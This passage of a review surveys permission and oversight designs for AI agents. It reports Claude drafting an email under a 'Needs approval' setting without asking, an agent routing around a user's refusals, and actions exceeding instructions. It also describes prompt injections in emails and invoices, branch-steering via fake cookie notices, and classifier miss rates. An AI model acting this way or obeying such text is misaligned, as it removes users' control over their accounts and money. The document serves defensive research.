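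These results show that the solver adds little overhead and grants less access. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure attack success or task completion. Their cost function also counts all methods equally, so it assigns a lower cost to a scope with one method that moves money than to a scope with ten that read a calendar. Developers can substitute another measure.

A more basic difficulty is that MiniScope derives permissions from the agent's plan, which hostile text may have changed. In the paper's example, an email about a film night includes an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly determines that the new plan needs full access to Gmail. The user then has to notice that this is more than her request required. If a forged invoice changes only the account number, the plan needs no new scope, so MiniScope doesn't prompt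 her.

### Writing rules for a purpose

*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) introduced Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and whatever context the developer treats as trusted. Ordinary code then compares each action the agent proposes with the policy. If the action breaks a rule, the agent receives the reason and can propose something else or ask the user.

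Conseca could in principle set a limit of $240 for this invoice and a different limit for the next one. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the design assumes the model writing the policy is safe. It also notes that a compromised planner could look for harmful actions that satisfy the policy. The reasons Conseca returns might help the planner find them.

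Policies written on demand can also be inconsistent, so an owner could get different protection for the same request on different days. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, had a model write policies repeatedly for the same functions, with its randomness set to the minimum. The policies had an average similarity of only 0.76, where 1 means identical. Their structure was more consistent (0.91) than their content (0.60).

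In the CSAgent system, developers prepare the policies with a language model's help before releasing an app. The system classes each function as normal, conditional or dangerous. Normal functions run freely, dangerous ones need the user's confirmation, and conditional ones have a separate policy for each likely purpose, called an intent. For example, the policy for deleting temporary files requires that the file be old and in a temporary folder, while the policy for deleting a particular file requires that the user named it.

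Each rule compares a current fact with a fixed value or another fact. In the plumber example, a rule could cap the amount entered in the payment form at the amount in the owner's request. When a request arrives, a language model selects the matching intents from the prepared list and extracts details such as the recipient. Code then checks every rule before the function runs.

Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on three benchmarks and compared it with their own version of an agent that writes and checks a policy before every action.

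| | AgentDojo | AgentBench | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent acts | Calls to tools | Typed commands | Taps on a screen |
| Attack success with policies written on demand | 4.82% | 1.00% | 5.09% |
| Attack success with CSAgent | 1.97% | 0.11% | 1.21% |
| Extra time with CSAgent | 48% | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Extra tokens with CSAgent | 34% | 200% | 7% |

The paper's headline figure, that CSAgent blocks 99.36 per cent of attacks, is based on a geometric mean of attack success rates, which the very low AgentBench result pulls down. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, 7.86 per cent of attacks still succeeded. Gong and colleagues attribute these to harmful content, which CSAgent doesn't address. AgentDojo was also the only benchmark with prompt injections. For the other two, the researchers paired requests with actions that didn't match them and checked whether CSAgent blocked the actions.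 This tests the rules, but not against an attacker who knows them.

The protection also stopped legitimate work. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, attack success fell from 45 per cent to zero, but the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 60 to 41 per cent. In the tasks based on the messaging service Slack, task completion under attack fell from 65 to 18 per cent. Many tasks depended on information from email or the web, which the researchers had labelled untrusted, and CSAgent stopped to ask about actions that relied on it. The test counted each stopped task as a failure, although an owner at her laptop could have let some of these tasks continue.

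The labels are crude. The researchers treated local files as trusted and email as untrusted, so the plumber's PDF would presumably be untrusted in the owner's inbox but trusted once she saved it to Downloads.

### Putting permissions on the resource

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resources an agent tries to use. Each application describes its resources as a tree. In a calendar, for example, years contain months and months contain days. A permission combines a branch of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. A bank could define a permission to create a payment to one named payee.

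When an agent calls a function, code supplied by the application uses the call and its details to determine which resources the call needs. AC4A subtracts everything the user has already granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. For example, if the agent has permission to read data for June but asks to read data for June and July, July remains and AC4A refuses the call.

The same permissions apply when the agent uses a web page. A configuration file links parts of the page to branches of the tree, and AC4A covers the forbidden parts before the agent receives the page. An agent without permission to read July's entries therefore can't read them by opening the calendar in a browser. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also warns that an agent may be able to achieve the same effect through a screen, a typed command, a script or a direct call. It cites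 a benchmark in which restricting a command left other routes open through permitted tools.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a noughts-and-crosses game and a flight booking that involved Outlook's calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's calendar could not see July or add an event in June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user allowed that particular flight, and it could not see the card details until the user allowed that too. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works on real sites, but they did not measure rates of attack success or task completion, or the mechanism's overhead.

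The configuration files are the weakest part of the design. Any part of a page that the file doesn't mention stays visible, which is the reverse of the default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and a site redesign can make the file wrong. Permissions also last until the user removes them. AC4A can't yet compare amounts, so to allow purchases under 200 dollars, an application would have to define them as a separate kind of resource. For the invoice, AC4A could restrict the payee more easily than the sum.

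### Who should write the policy

A policy that a model writes for each request can fit tasks nobody foresaw, but the model may get it wrong or an attacker may influence it. Fixed rules behave the same way every time, but someone must define the permissions and categories beforehand. All four systems use ordinary code to check the agent's actions, but they differ in who writes the policy and what information the writer receives.

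| System | Who writes the policy | What the writer receives |
|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | A solver, with the user's approval | The agent's plan, public lists of scopes and earlier grants |
| Conseca | A language model, for each request | The request, trusted context and tool documentation |
| CSAgent | Developers and a language model, before release | The app's documentation or source code, but no user's request |
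| AC4A | The user, or a language model if she prefers | Her description of the access, her request or the agent's plan |

CSAgent still leaves part of the decision to a model, because a second model uses the request to select the intent. This model has a narrower choice than Conseca's because it picks from a prepared list, but it can still pick wrongly. AC4A offers a mode in which a model grants whatever the agent turns out to need. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a log.

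Keeping web pages and messages away from the policy-writer helps, but it doesn't guarantee that its input is safe. Zhu and colleagues trust the user's instructions but not everything in the prompt, because users may paste in text from elsewhere. CSAgent treats the whole instruction as harmless. If the owner copied the invoice into her request, any hostile text in the invoice would reach the model that selects the policy.

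The evidence favours rules for work that a solver can do exactly, such as finding the smallest set of scopes for a known plan. It doesn't show that rules can work out what the user meant, and models are better at that. *ActGov* (2026) combines the two by having a model propose policies and a solver search them for gaps and conflicts. The solver can establish that the rules are consistent with each other and with fixed security requirements, but not that they match the user's intent, such as which plumber the user meant.

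*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes that each source may fill in only certain parts of a permission, and that none may widen what the user authorised. The invoice could supply a reference number but not the destination of the money. This looks especially useful for payments, because it limits the effect of a forged document regardless of who writes the policy, but it would also prevent the assistant from paying an honest new plumber without help.

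These systems are difficult to compare by their published results. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and argues that tests should measure wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

### Why clicks are harder to control

The effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Position (450, 320) could hold a button that pays a bill or one that closes a window. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of Hardy's confused deputy problem. The agent has the authority to click, but it may be wrong about what it is clicking because it misread the screen, received an altered screenshot, or clicked just after the screen changed.

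Recognising the button isn't always enough to decide whether to allow a click. Liu and colleagues built a guard that examines the image around each click and the agent's stated reasons. In a test with 13 scenarios, the guard blocked a legitimate click on "Send" and a deletion the user had requested. They concluded that no click-level check could avoid these two errors, because the buttons look the same in harmful and harmless use.

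Software can recover some of the meaning of what is on screen from the app's underlying structure. *Tactile* (2026) uses the accessibility information that apps provide for tools such as screen readers. This information includes a button's name, role and state separately from its position, and an agent can often press the button directly. CSAgent goes further on Android by finding the code that runs when someone taps a button, but its automatic analysis needs the app's source code.

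For websites, Christodorescu and colleagues favour checking the message the browser sends to the server, as a system called ceLLMate does. No matter how the agent fills in the bank's form, the message should contain the payee and the amount, so a rule can refer to them. The site's developers have to help explain what the messages mean, and ordinary desktop programs may have no equivalent place to check.

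### Planning before reading the screen

Another approach stops text on the screen from changing the agent's plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) split the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request but never sees the screen, and it writes the complete plan as a program before anything runs. A second model reads the screen and returns the values the program needs, such as the position of a button or whether a login page is showing. Hostile text can cause the second model to return wrong values, but it can't add a step to the program.

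The planner must anticipate what the screen might show, which makes planning difficult. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo, where the agent uses well-defined tools. Many branches were fallbacks that a given run never used.

Foerster and colleagues tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and report that it retains up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the separation, the agent completed 62 (57 per cent) with the separation in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28 per cent) when it had a single attempt. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to a payment, since an owner wouldn't want her assistant to try five times and see which attempt worked.

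The method used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Performance depended mainly on the planner, so models newer than the 2025 ones tested may lose less performance.

The separation also leaves a weakness that the researchers call branch steering. Most plans for browsing include a step that closes cookie notices. An advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can get the agent to click through to the attacker's site without adding any instruction to the plan. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, checking the page's underlying structure and asking a second model, but their attacks got past both.

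At each step, *Secure-CUA* (2026) fixes the agent's program before the agent reads untrusted parts of the screen, then keeps the selected target unchanged until the click. Its guarantee that the click lands on the intended target assumes that the agent can locate things on the screen accurately, an ability Liu and colleagues doubt.

For the plumber's invoice, a separated planner could write "read the account number from the invoice, enter it in the payment form, pay". Text hidden in the PDF couldn't add a transfer from savings. But the account number would still come from the PDF, and the plan wouldn't stop a payment to a forged one.

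### A policy for the plumber's invoice

Suppose the owner types "Pay the plumber's 240-dollar invoice". A careful system might derive this policy:

| Part of the task | What the policy allows | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read one message from the plumber's address and its attachment, with no sending or deleting | Her request and her contacts |
| Bank pages | Open the payment form, with savings and past transactions hidden | The bank's description of its pages |
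| Amount | One payment of at most 240 dollars from the current account | Her request |
| Payee | The account number on the invoice | The invoice |
| Time | Until the payment goes through, or 15 minutes at most | A default setting |

None of the four systems has been shown to do all of this. MiniScope would probably let the assistant read the whole mailbox and make any payment, because OAuth scopes are rarely finer than that. CSAgent's rules can compare the payment amount with the request, and AC4A can hide parts of the bank's page. If the agent works by clicking, enforcing the last two payment limits also requires checking the bank's form or the message it sends.

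Even if every limit works, the assistant could still pay an invoice that was already settled, misread a digit of the account number, or send 240 dollars to a forger who has broken into the plumber's mailbox.

Limiting the payee line to the account she has saved under the plumber's name would stop the forger. Allowing any saved payee would also stop the forger, but the assistant could then pay her window cleaner by mistake. If the plumber is new or really has changed banks, someone has to check the account number against another source, for instance by calling the plumber on a phone number she already had.

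## Permission prompts and how people answer them

Even a careful policy leaves questions that software can't answer, such as whether a new account number belongs to the plumber. The usual fallback is a permission prompt, a message that asks the owner to allow or refuse an action before the agent continues. A prompt protects her only if she decides well, which depends partly on when it appears and what information it includes.

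### When to ask

A system can ask for every permission at installation, but the agent has no task yet. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues suggest that installation could still be a suitable time to set up a few lasting connections, such as access to an online account.

Phones mostly show permission prompts while an app is running, often the first time it tries to use something such as the camera, and can then save the answer. Wu and colleagues say this suits apps because they need only a few resources and the prompt appears while the user is doing something related. With an agent, a saved answer may later apply to very different tasks. Prompting at every use, which macOS 27.3 offers for controlling other apps, ties each answer to the current task but produces many more prompts.

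A system can also avoid a permission prompt by treating the user's action as permission. Roesner and colleagues proposed this in 2012 and called it user-driven access control. For example, a user who presses a camera button supplied by the operating system has shown that she wants a photograph, so the system can let the app use the camera for that purpose. Dragging the invoice into the assistant's window works in much the same way.

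Agents fit this approach badly because people use them to avoid doing each step themselves. The owner types one request, and the agent opens the mail, the attachment and the payment form. If the agent can also press the system's button, the press no longer shows what the owner wants.

### What proposals and products offer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems in which permissions can differ between users. It sorts them by how users state a policy, how the system turns their input into the policy it applies, and how the system detects violations. Each row of the table runs from least to most user control.

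| Step | Options |
|---|---|
| Specification | None; ordinary language; security labels such as "public" and "private"; a choice from fixed options; structured rules; any policy, including a full program |
| Derivation | No input from the user; a model predicts the policy from her request or the context; a model translates what she wrote; ordinary code translates it; the system applies her policy exactly |
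| Enforcement | The agent's own cooperation; checks by the tool's maker; a model that judges compliance; checking code that a model writes for each request; checking code that a model writes once from the policy; ordinary code; the user, in real time |

Conseca and CSAgent, for example, don't ask the user for a policy, which saves her effort but gives her little say in the result.

Many of the 21 proposals aimed to reduce the user's effort, define policies formally or enforce them predictably, but none of the 21 achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

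Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Only three of the 21 proposals relied on asking the user during the task, but four of the five products did so at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action its permissions covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail there without asking.

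Some settings didn't do what their names suggested. Claude let the user mark an action as "Needs approval", but sometimes created an email draft under that setting without asking. Its log recorded that the action needed no approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times. A draft does little harm, but the user had chosen to approve the action herself, and she could enforce that only by removing Claude's access to the tool.

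Claude Cowork, which works on files, didn't let users withdraw access to a folder in an existing session. A new session started without the old permissions, but the earlier session still had them when reopened. Codex had a clearer setting for its automated reviewer, which was off by default. Users who turned it on could turn it off again at any time. The setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't have the reviewer check file edits while she approved emails herself.

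These walkthroughs show what the products did in early summer, and the companies may have changed them since. Michael and Roesner complain more broadly that the products left users with either frequent prompts or a reviewer they could barely see or control.

### What people share with an agent

Wu and colleagues tested how well people's answers match what a task needs. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools for purposes such as travel, shopping and banking. Each time, they could share or refuse, either permanently or only once. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need.

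Of the participants, 97 per cent shared too much at least once, and nine in ten did so in at least 15.4 per cent of the requests they saw. Under-sharing was less common, but only 8.9 per cent of participants never did it. They were most guarded with sensitive information, and withheld a child's name 65 per cent of the time. They over-shared the name of a Slack workspace in 89 per cent of cases, probably because it seemed harmless and they weren't sure whether the tool needed it.

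The assistant's mistakes made people somewhat more careful. When requests included unnecessary data, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2 to 25.6 per cent. But participants still shared unnecessary items in about 38 per cent of cases when they recognised them as unnecessary, compared with about 78 per cent when they wrongly thought them necessary.

The size of the problem outside the study is uncertain. Wu and colleagues first asked participants about their privacy concerns and put a warning beside each permission question, which should have made them more careful than usual. But the data was imaginary, so participants risked nothing by sharing it.

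The researchers then built a program to predict these choices, so that an agent could ask less often. It combines a language model, which reads the user's earlier decisions, with a method that finds people who made similar decisions. It predicted 85.1 per cent of permanent decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent when it made only high-confidence predictions, but this left about three-quarters of the decisions to the user.

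As a baseline, a program that always shared would have been right 69 per cent of the time, because participants had chosen to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions. The predictor was right only 66.9 per cent of the time when it had no record of a user's past decisions. Decisions from one to four earlier requests raised this to 77.7 per cent. Even with the full record, it would have shared 15.2 per cent of the data that users wanted to withhold.

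A predictor of this kind also learns what people chose, whether or not they chose well. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approvals can reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that a system shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. If the owner approves ten payments without reading them, a predictor may predict that she wants the eleventh to go through.

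### Rules that users write

Users could instead write rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026) compared this with two alternatives in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 served the day's stated goals. The other 7 went beyond those goals, which Yan calls overreach. Examples include buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

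One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model had already decided which actions could run and which the participant should see. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
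|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

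The approval rate may be higher partly because less cautious people answered more of the prompts. Someone who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it. This can't explain the whole difference, because even when actions in blocked categories are counted, 60 per cent of overreach actions ran in the group that wrote rules, compared with 40 per cent in the group that approved each action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study doesn't show why they approved more.

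Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them. The rules group's difference from automated review is less certain than its difference from approving each action, because the difference from automated review was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

People also don't always object to overreach. In the group that approved each action, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had requested the call. Approving a free phone call isn't obviously a mistake. Private information is a clearer case, because the day's goals never required access to it. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach, yet just 10 of 35 participants chose it. The others had a reason to keep the choice open, because they didn't know when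 they wrote their rules that the agent wouldn't need access.

The owner in the plumber example would face the same difficulty. "Never spend money" would stop the assistant from paying any bill, and "always allow spending" would allow far too much. With only these broad categories, "ask" is the sensible choice, so she would still have to answer prompts.

### The approval-fatigue argument

Critics of permission prompts often cite approval fatigue. They argue that agents ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention, and that an approval given without attention is weak evidence that the action was safe. Some steps in this argument have stronger evidence than others.

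Prompts are frequent in programming. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Of the 290 reports it analyzes, 80 involved automatic approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that bypasses permissions. There is less evidence about household tasks. An agent may ask for permission once or twice when paying a bill, but one that handles all of a day's errands would ask more often.

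An experiment that Anthropic commissioned directly supports the second step, that frequent prompts lower attention. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

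Some users also say they have become less careful with permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, a third reported this decline. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

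But fatigue can't be the main reason for the failures in Anthropic's experiment, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless from the start. They may also not have understood what the commands did. Yan's results also suggest a cause other than fatigue, since participants who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved each action, but approved more of the overreach they saw.

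The last step, from low attention to an uninformative approval, can be put in numbers. An approval is informative only if people approve safe actions more often than dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule:

odds of danger after approval = odds of danger before × (approval rate for dangerous actions ÷ approval rate for safe actions)

Anthropic's testers approved 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of all prompts, which is a rough estimate of the rate for safe actions. At these rates, if 1 per cent of requests were dangerous, about 0.9 per cent of approved requests would be dangerous too. The calculation is rough because the two rates come from different groups, but it suggests that these approval decisions did little to reduce the proportion of dangerous actions.

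In Yan's study, people who approved each action let through 40.3 per cent of the overreach and 94.1 per cent of the actions that the task required. The ratio of these two rates is about 0.43, so their approval cut the odds of overreach by more than half. They saw only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The argument against permission prompts is therefore much stronger for long runs of technical prompts than for prompts in general.

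Anthropic reports that users reject 3 per cent of Claude's individual permission requests and 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate for permission requests doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because if 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a careful reader will approve about 97 per cent of them. The gap partly reflects taste, since people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, but users evidently do engage with some kinds of question.

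Prompts can also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains, so even an attentive user can't tell from the command what it will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) considers designs that show more, from the details of the action to its links with earlier actions and their combined consequences. In the invoice example, such a prompt could show that the assistant has already paid the plumber this week. These designs depend on the prompt accurately describing what the agent will do.

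### Letting a model review the agent

If people review permission prompts badly, a second model might do better. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile text in a document doesn't reach it directly.

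The classifier works in two stages. A fast yes-or-no filter runs first and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the case before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6 per cent. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Its performance didn't decline over a session. Anthropic designed the study and sells auto mode, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The result shows that auto mode's classifier recognises obvious danger much better than people clicking through a coding session.

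Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

The classifier does less well when the danger is less obvious. Yan notes that automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority on AmPermBench, a test that uses deliberately ambiguous requests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes what appears to be the same test and reports that auto mode missed 81 per cent of such actions. The other rows in the table come from Anthropic's two accounts, including an exercise in which Apollo Research,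 a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding work.

| What the reviewer had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |
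| Dangerous actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios about running computer systems | 81% |

The 81 per cent figure includes some actions that the classifier never checked. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the current project without review, and according to Machine Heart, many risky changes got through that way. These are still failures for the user, but a better classifier wouldn't fix them. The figure may also be out of date, since Anthropic has described several later improvements. Without testing people on the same ambiguous scenarios, the figure doesn't show that they would do better.

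Anthropic's own test on 52 real actions suggests why ambiguous requests are hard to handle. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, and "sort out the plumber's bill" doesn't clearly authorise a transfer from savings. The 17 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems.

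Sending doubtful cases back to the user doesn't necessarily solve this. In Yan's automated-review group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. Auto mode partly avoids this weakness by blocking actions instead of asking, but it also blocks some legitimate ones. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, it blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

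A refusal from a person or a classifier may also cover less than the user intended. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. An owner who refuses a transfer from savings may mean "don't use my savings", but the agent may take it to mean "don't use this form".

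Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individual and team plans. Auto mode will therefore soon review far more than code, but its published safety figures are for Claude Code. If an agent tried to pay a forged account, auto mode's classifier could compare the payment with the owner's request and block one for 24,000 dollars, but it wouldn't have access to the invoice. Unless the owner had typed the account number herself, the classifier couldn't check whether the agent had read it from the PDF or made it up, or whether it belonged to the plumber.

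## What shows that the user is present

The studies of permission prompts assumed that the person answering was the user. On a real laptop, a housemate, a child or a program that controls the mouse could also click "Allow". A system that relies on the owner's consent therefore needs a sign that the owner is present, and the usual signs show quite different things.

### Five meanings of "the user is there"

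| What the system needs to know | Usual signal | How it could mislead when the assistant pays the plumber |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is at the device | A touch | A housemate brushes the trackpad |
| That person is the owner | A fingerprint, face or PIN | The housemate knows her PIN |
| The owner is paying attention | Her gaze, or which window is active | The bank's page is in front of her while she talks on the phone |
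| The owner intends an action | A deliberate button press | She presses "Continue" to dismiss a message, and the payment goes ahead |
| The owner approves this action | A confirmation that her device signs after she agrees | She confirms 240 dollars to an account number she hasn't checked |

Engineers use "user presence" for evidence that someone is at the device and "user verification" for evidence that this person is the authorized user. An approval is the user's agreement to one particular action after seeing its details.

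A signal lower in the table doesn't guarantee the ones above it. For example, a deliberate press shows what the person pressing wanted, but doesn't show who that person was. Signals also go out of date. A fingerprint scan at nine o'clock is good evidence that the owner was there at that time, but the owner may have left the house by ten.

### The two flags in a passkey sign-in

WebAuthn is the web standard behind passkeys, which replace a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and an authenticator holds the private key. The authenticator can be a phone, a security key, or a chip or program in the laptop. When the user signs in, the site sends a random challenge and the authenticator signs it along with two yes-or-no flags, UP for user presence and UV for user verification.

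The current version of the standard, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), defines a test of user presence as a simple interaction with the authenticator, typically a touch. The definition excludes biometrics, passwords and PINs, so the UP flag shows only that somebody touched the authenticator. To set the UV flag, the authenticator has to check something like a fingerprint or a PIN.

Even the UV flag doesn't identify a particular person. W3C assumes that each authenticator has one user and counts everyone who shares it as that user. If a couple have both enrolled their fingerprints on a tablet, or both know its PIN, either can set the flag. A site also mustn't rely on the flag the first time a passkey sets it, because the site has no reason yet to trust that authenticator's checks.

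Some uses of passkeys require less than this. By default, a site requests user verification but doesn't require it, so a touch alone may be enough. A site can also ask the browser to create a passkey without a prominent prompt if the user has already agreed to have one. The browser then doesn't normally require either test, so a new passkey can be added to the account without fresh evidence that anyone is at the device.

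Neither flag shows that the user paid attention or gave approval. W3C defines user consent as agreeing to what one is being asked, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. The standard treats a touch or fingerprint as a sign of consent, although the authenticator can't measure understanding. An ordinary sign-in also contains no payee or amount, and a security key without a screen couldn't display them. The session stays open after sign-in, so the assistant can make a payment at eleven o'clock with no human involvement except a touch at nine.

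### From a presence signal to permission

Some systems grant permission on a presence signal alone. In zero-interaction login, a computer unlocks when the owner's phone comes near. The phone is a token device, meaning that the system treats its nearness as a sign that the owner is near. Suppose the owner lets her assistant pay bills whenever her phone is beside the laptop. This rule is safe only if four premises hold for each payment.

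| Premise | What breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The signal comes from the enrolled device | Impersonation | The laptop recognises the phone only by its Bluetooth name, and another phone uses the same name |
| 2. That device is near | A relay attack, in which someone forwards messages between distant devices | The phone is with her at work, but the laptop at home treats it as nearby |
| 3. Its owner is with it | Loss, theft, lending or forgetfulness | The phone is charging beside the laptop while she is at lunch |
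| 4. The owner wants this action | Another person or program acts, or she has misunderstood | The assistant pays a forged invoice while she writes an email |

Ordinary cryptography supports premise 1 well. The phone and the computer share a secret key, and the phone proves that it has the key by answering a challenge. But the phone gives the same answer no matter who is holding it. *Walk-Unlock* (Shrestha, Mohamed and Saxena, 2016) calls existing zero-interaction systems completely broken once an attacker has the token device.

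To address premise 3, they have the phone and a smartwatch recognise how the owner walks, and answer the computer only if the walk is hers. They recorded 18 students walking about seven metres to a computer, 50 times each. With both devices, the system wrongly rejected the owner 0.2 per cent of the time and wrongly accepted someone else 0.3 per cent of the time. People who deliberately imitated the owner's walk were accepted in 4.55 per cent of attempts on average.

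These are good results for a small group who all used the same model of phone and watch. But the check covers only the user's arrival. Shrestha and colleagues mention that one participant put his phone on the desk before logging in. If he later went to lunch without it, the phone would still be near the computer.

Better evidence for the first three premises can't make up for weak evidence for the fourth. The probability that all four hold is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of each later premise given the ones before it. If these probabilities are 99 per cent for each of the first three premises and 90 per cent for the fourth, the product is about 87 per cent. Making the first three certain would raise it only to 90 per cent.

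Designers of login systems could mostly ignore premise 4 because the owner at the keyboard was usually the one acting, but they can't ignore it when an agent is in the session. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a version of passkeys for agents that replaces the UP and UV flags with two others. One shows that an action falls within a mandate the user signed in advance, and the other shows that a human approved the specific action.

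Both flags are directly relevant to premise 4. The second still depends on someone using an ordinary passkey to approve a summary of the action, so it can't show that the person read the summary. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, and there are no results on how people would use it.

### Noticing that the user has left

A system also has to detect when the user is no longer present. The usual method is an idle lock, which locks the screen after a period without input. The delay has to be long enough not to interrupt someone who is reading, but a longer delay also leaves the computer unlocked for longer after they have gone. If the system counts an agent's clicks as input, the agent can keep the screen unlocked after the user has left.

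In 2014, Mare and colleagues proposed a faster method called ZEBRA. They designed it with hospitals in mind, where staff share computers and often walk away without logging out. Measuring how near staff are doesn't work well there, because they may stay close by. Instead, the user wears a bracelet with motion sensors on the hand that holds the mouse. The computer records when someone types, scrolls or moves a hand between the keyboard and the mouse. A classifier uses the bracelet's data to identify which of these the wearer was doing, and the computer logs the user out when the two sequences stop matching.

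ZEBRA only compares two records of the same moments, so it doesn't need to learn how a particular person types. According to *Assentication* (2017), a paper on recognising people by how they sit, ZEBRA's designers claimed that it could identify the right user with 85 per cent accuracy within 11 seconds and an adversary within 50 seconds.

Huhta, Shrestha and colleagues built a complete version with an ordinary smartwatch and tested it on 20 people filling in web forms (*Pitfalls in Designing Zero-Effort Deauthentication*, 2015). The system compared 20 interactions at a time, which took about 13 seconds on average, and required 60 per cent of them to match. The table gives the results for the strictest setting, which logs the user out after one failed comparison.

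| Who was using the computer | Result |
|---|---|
| The right user | None logged out in 10 minutes |
| Someone else, by accident (simulated with mismatched recordings) | 78% logged out after one comparison, and all but one after five |
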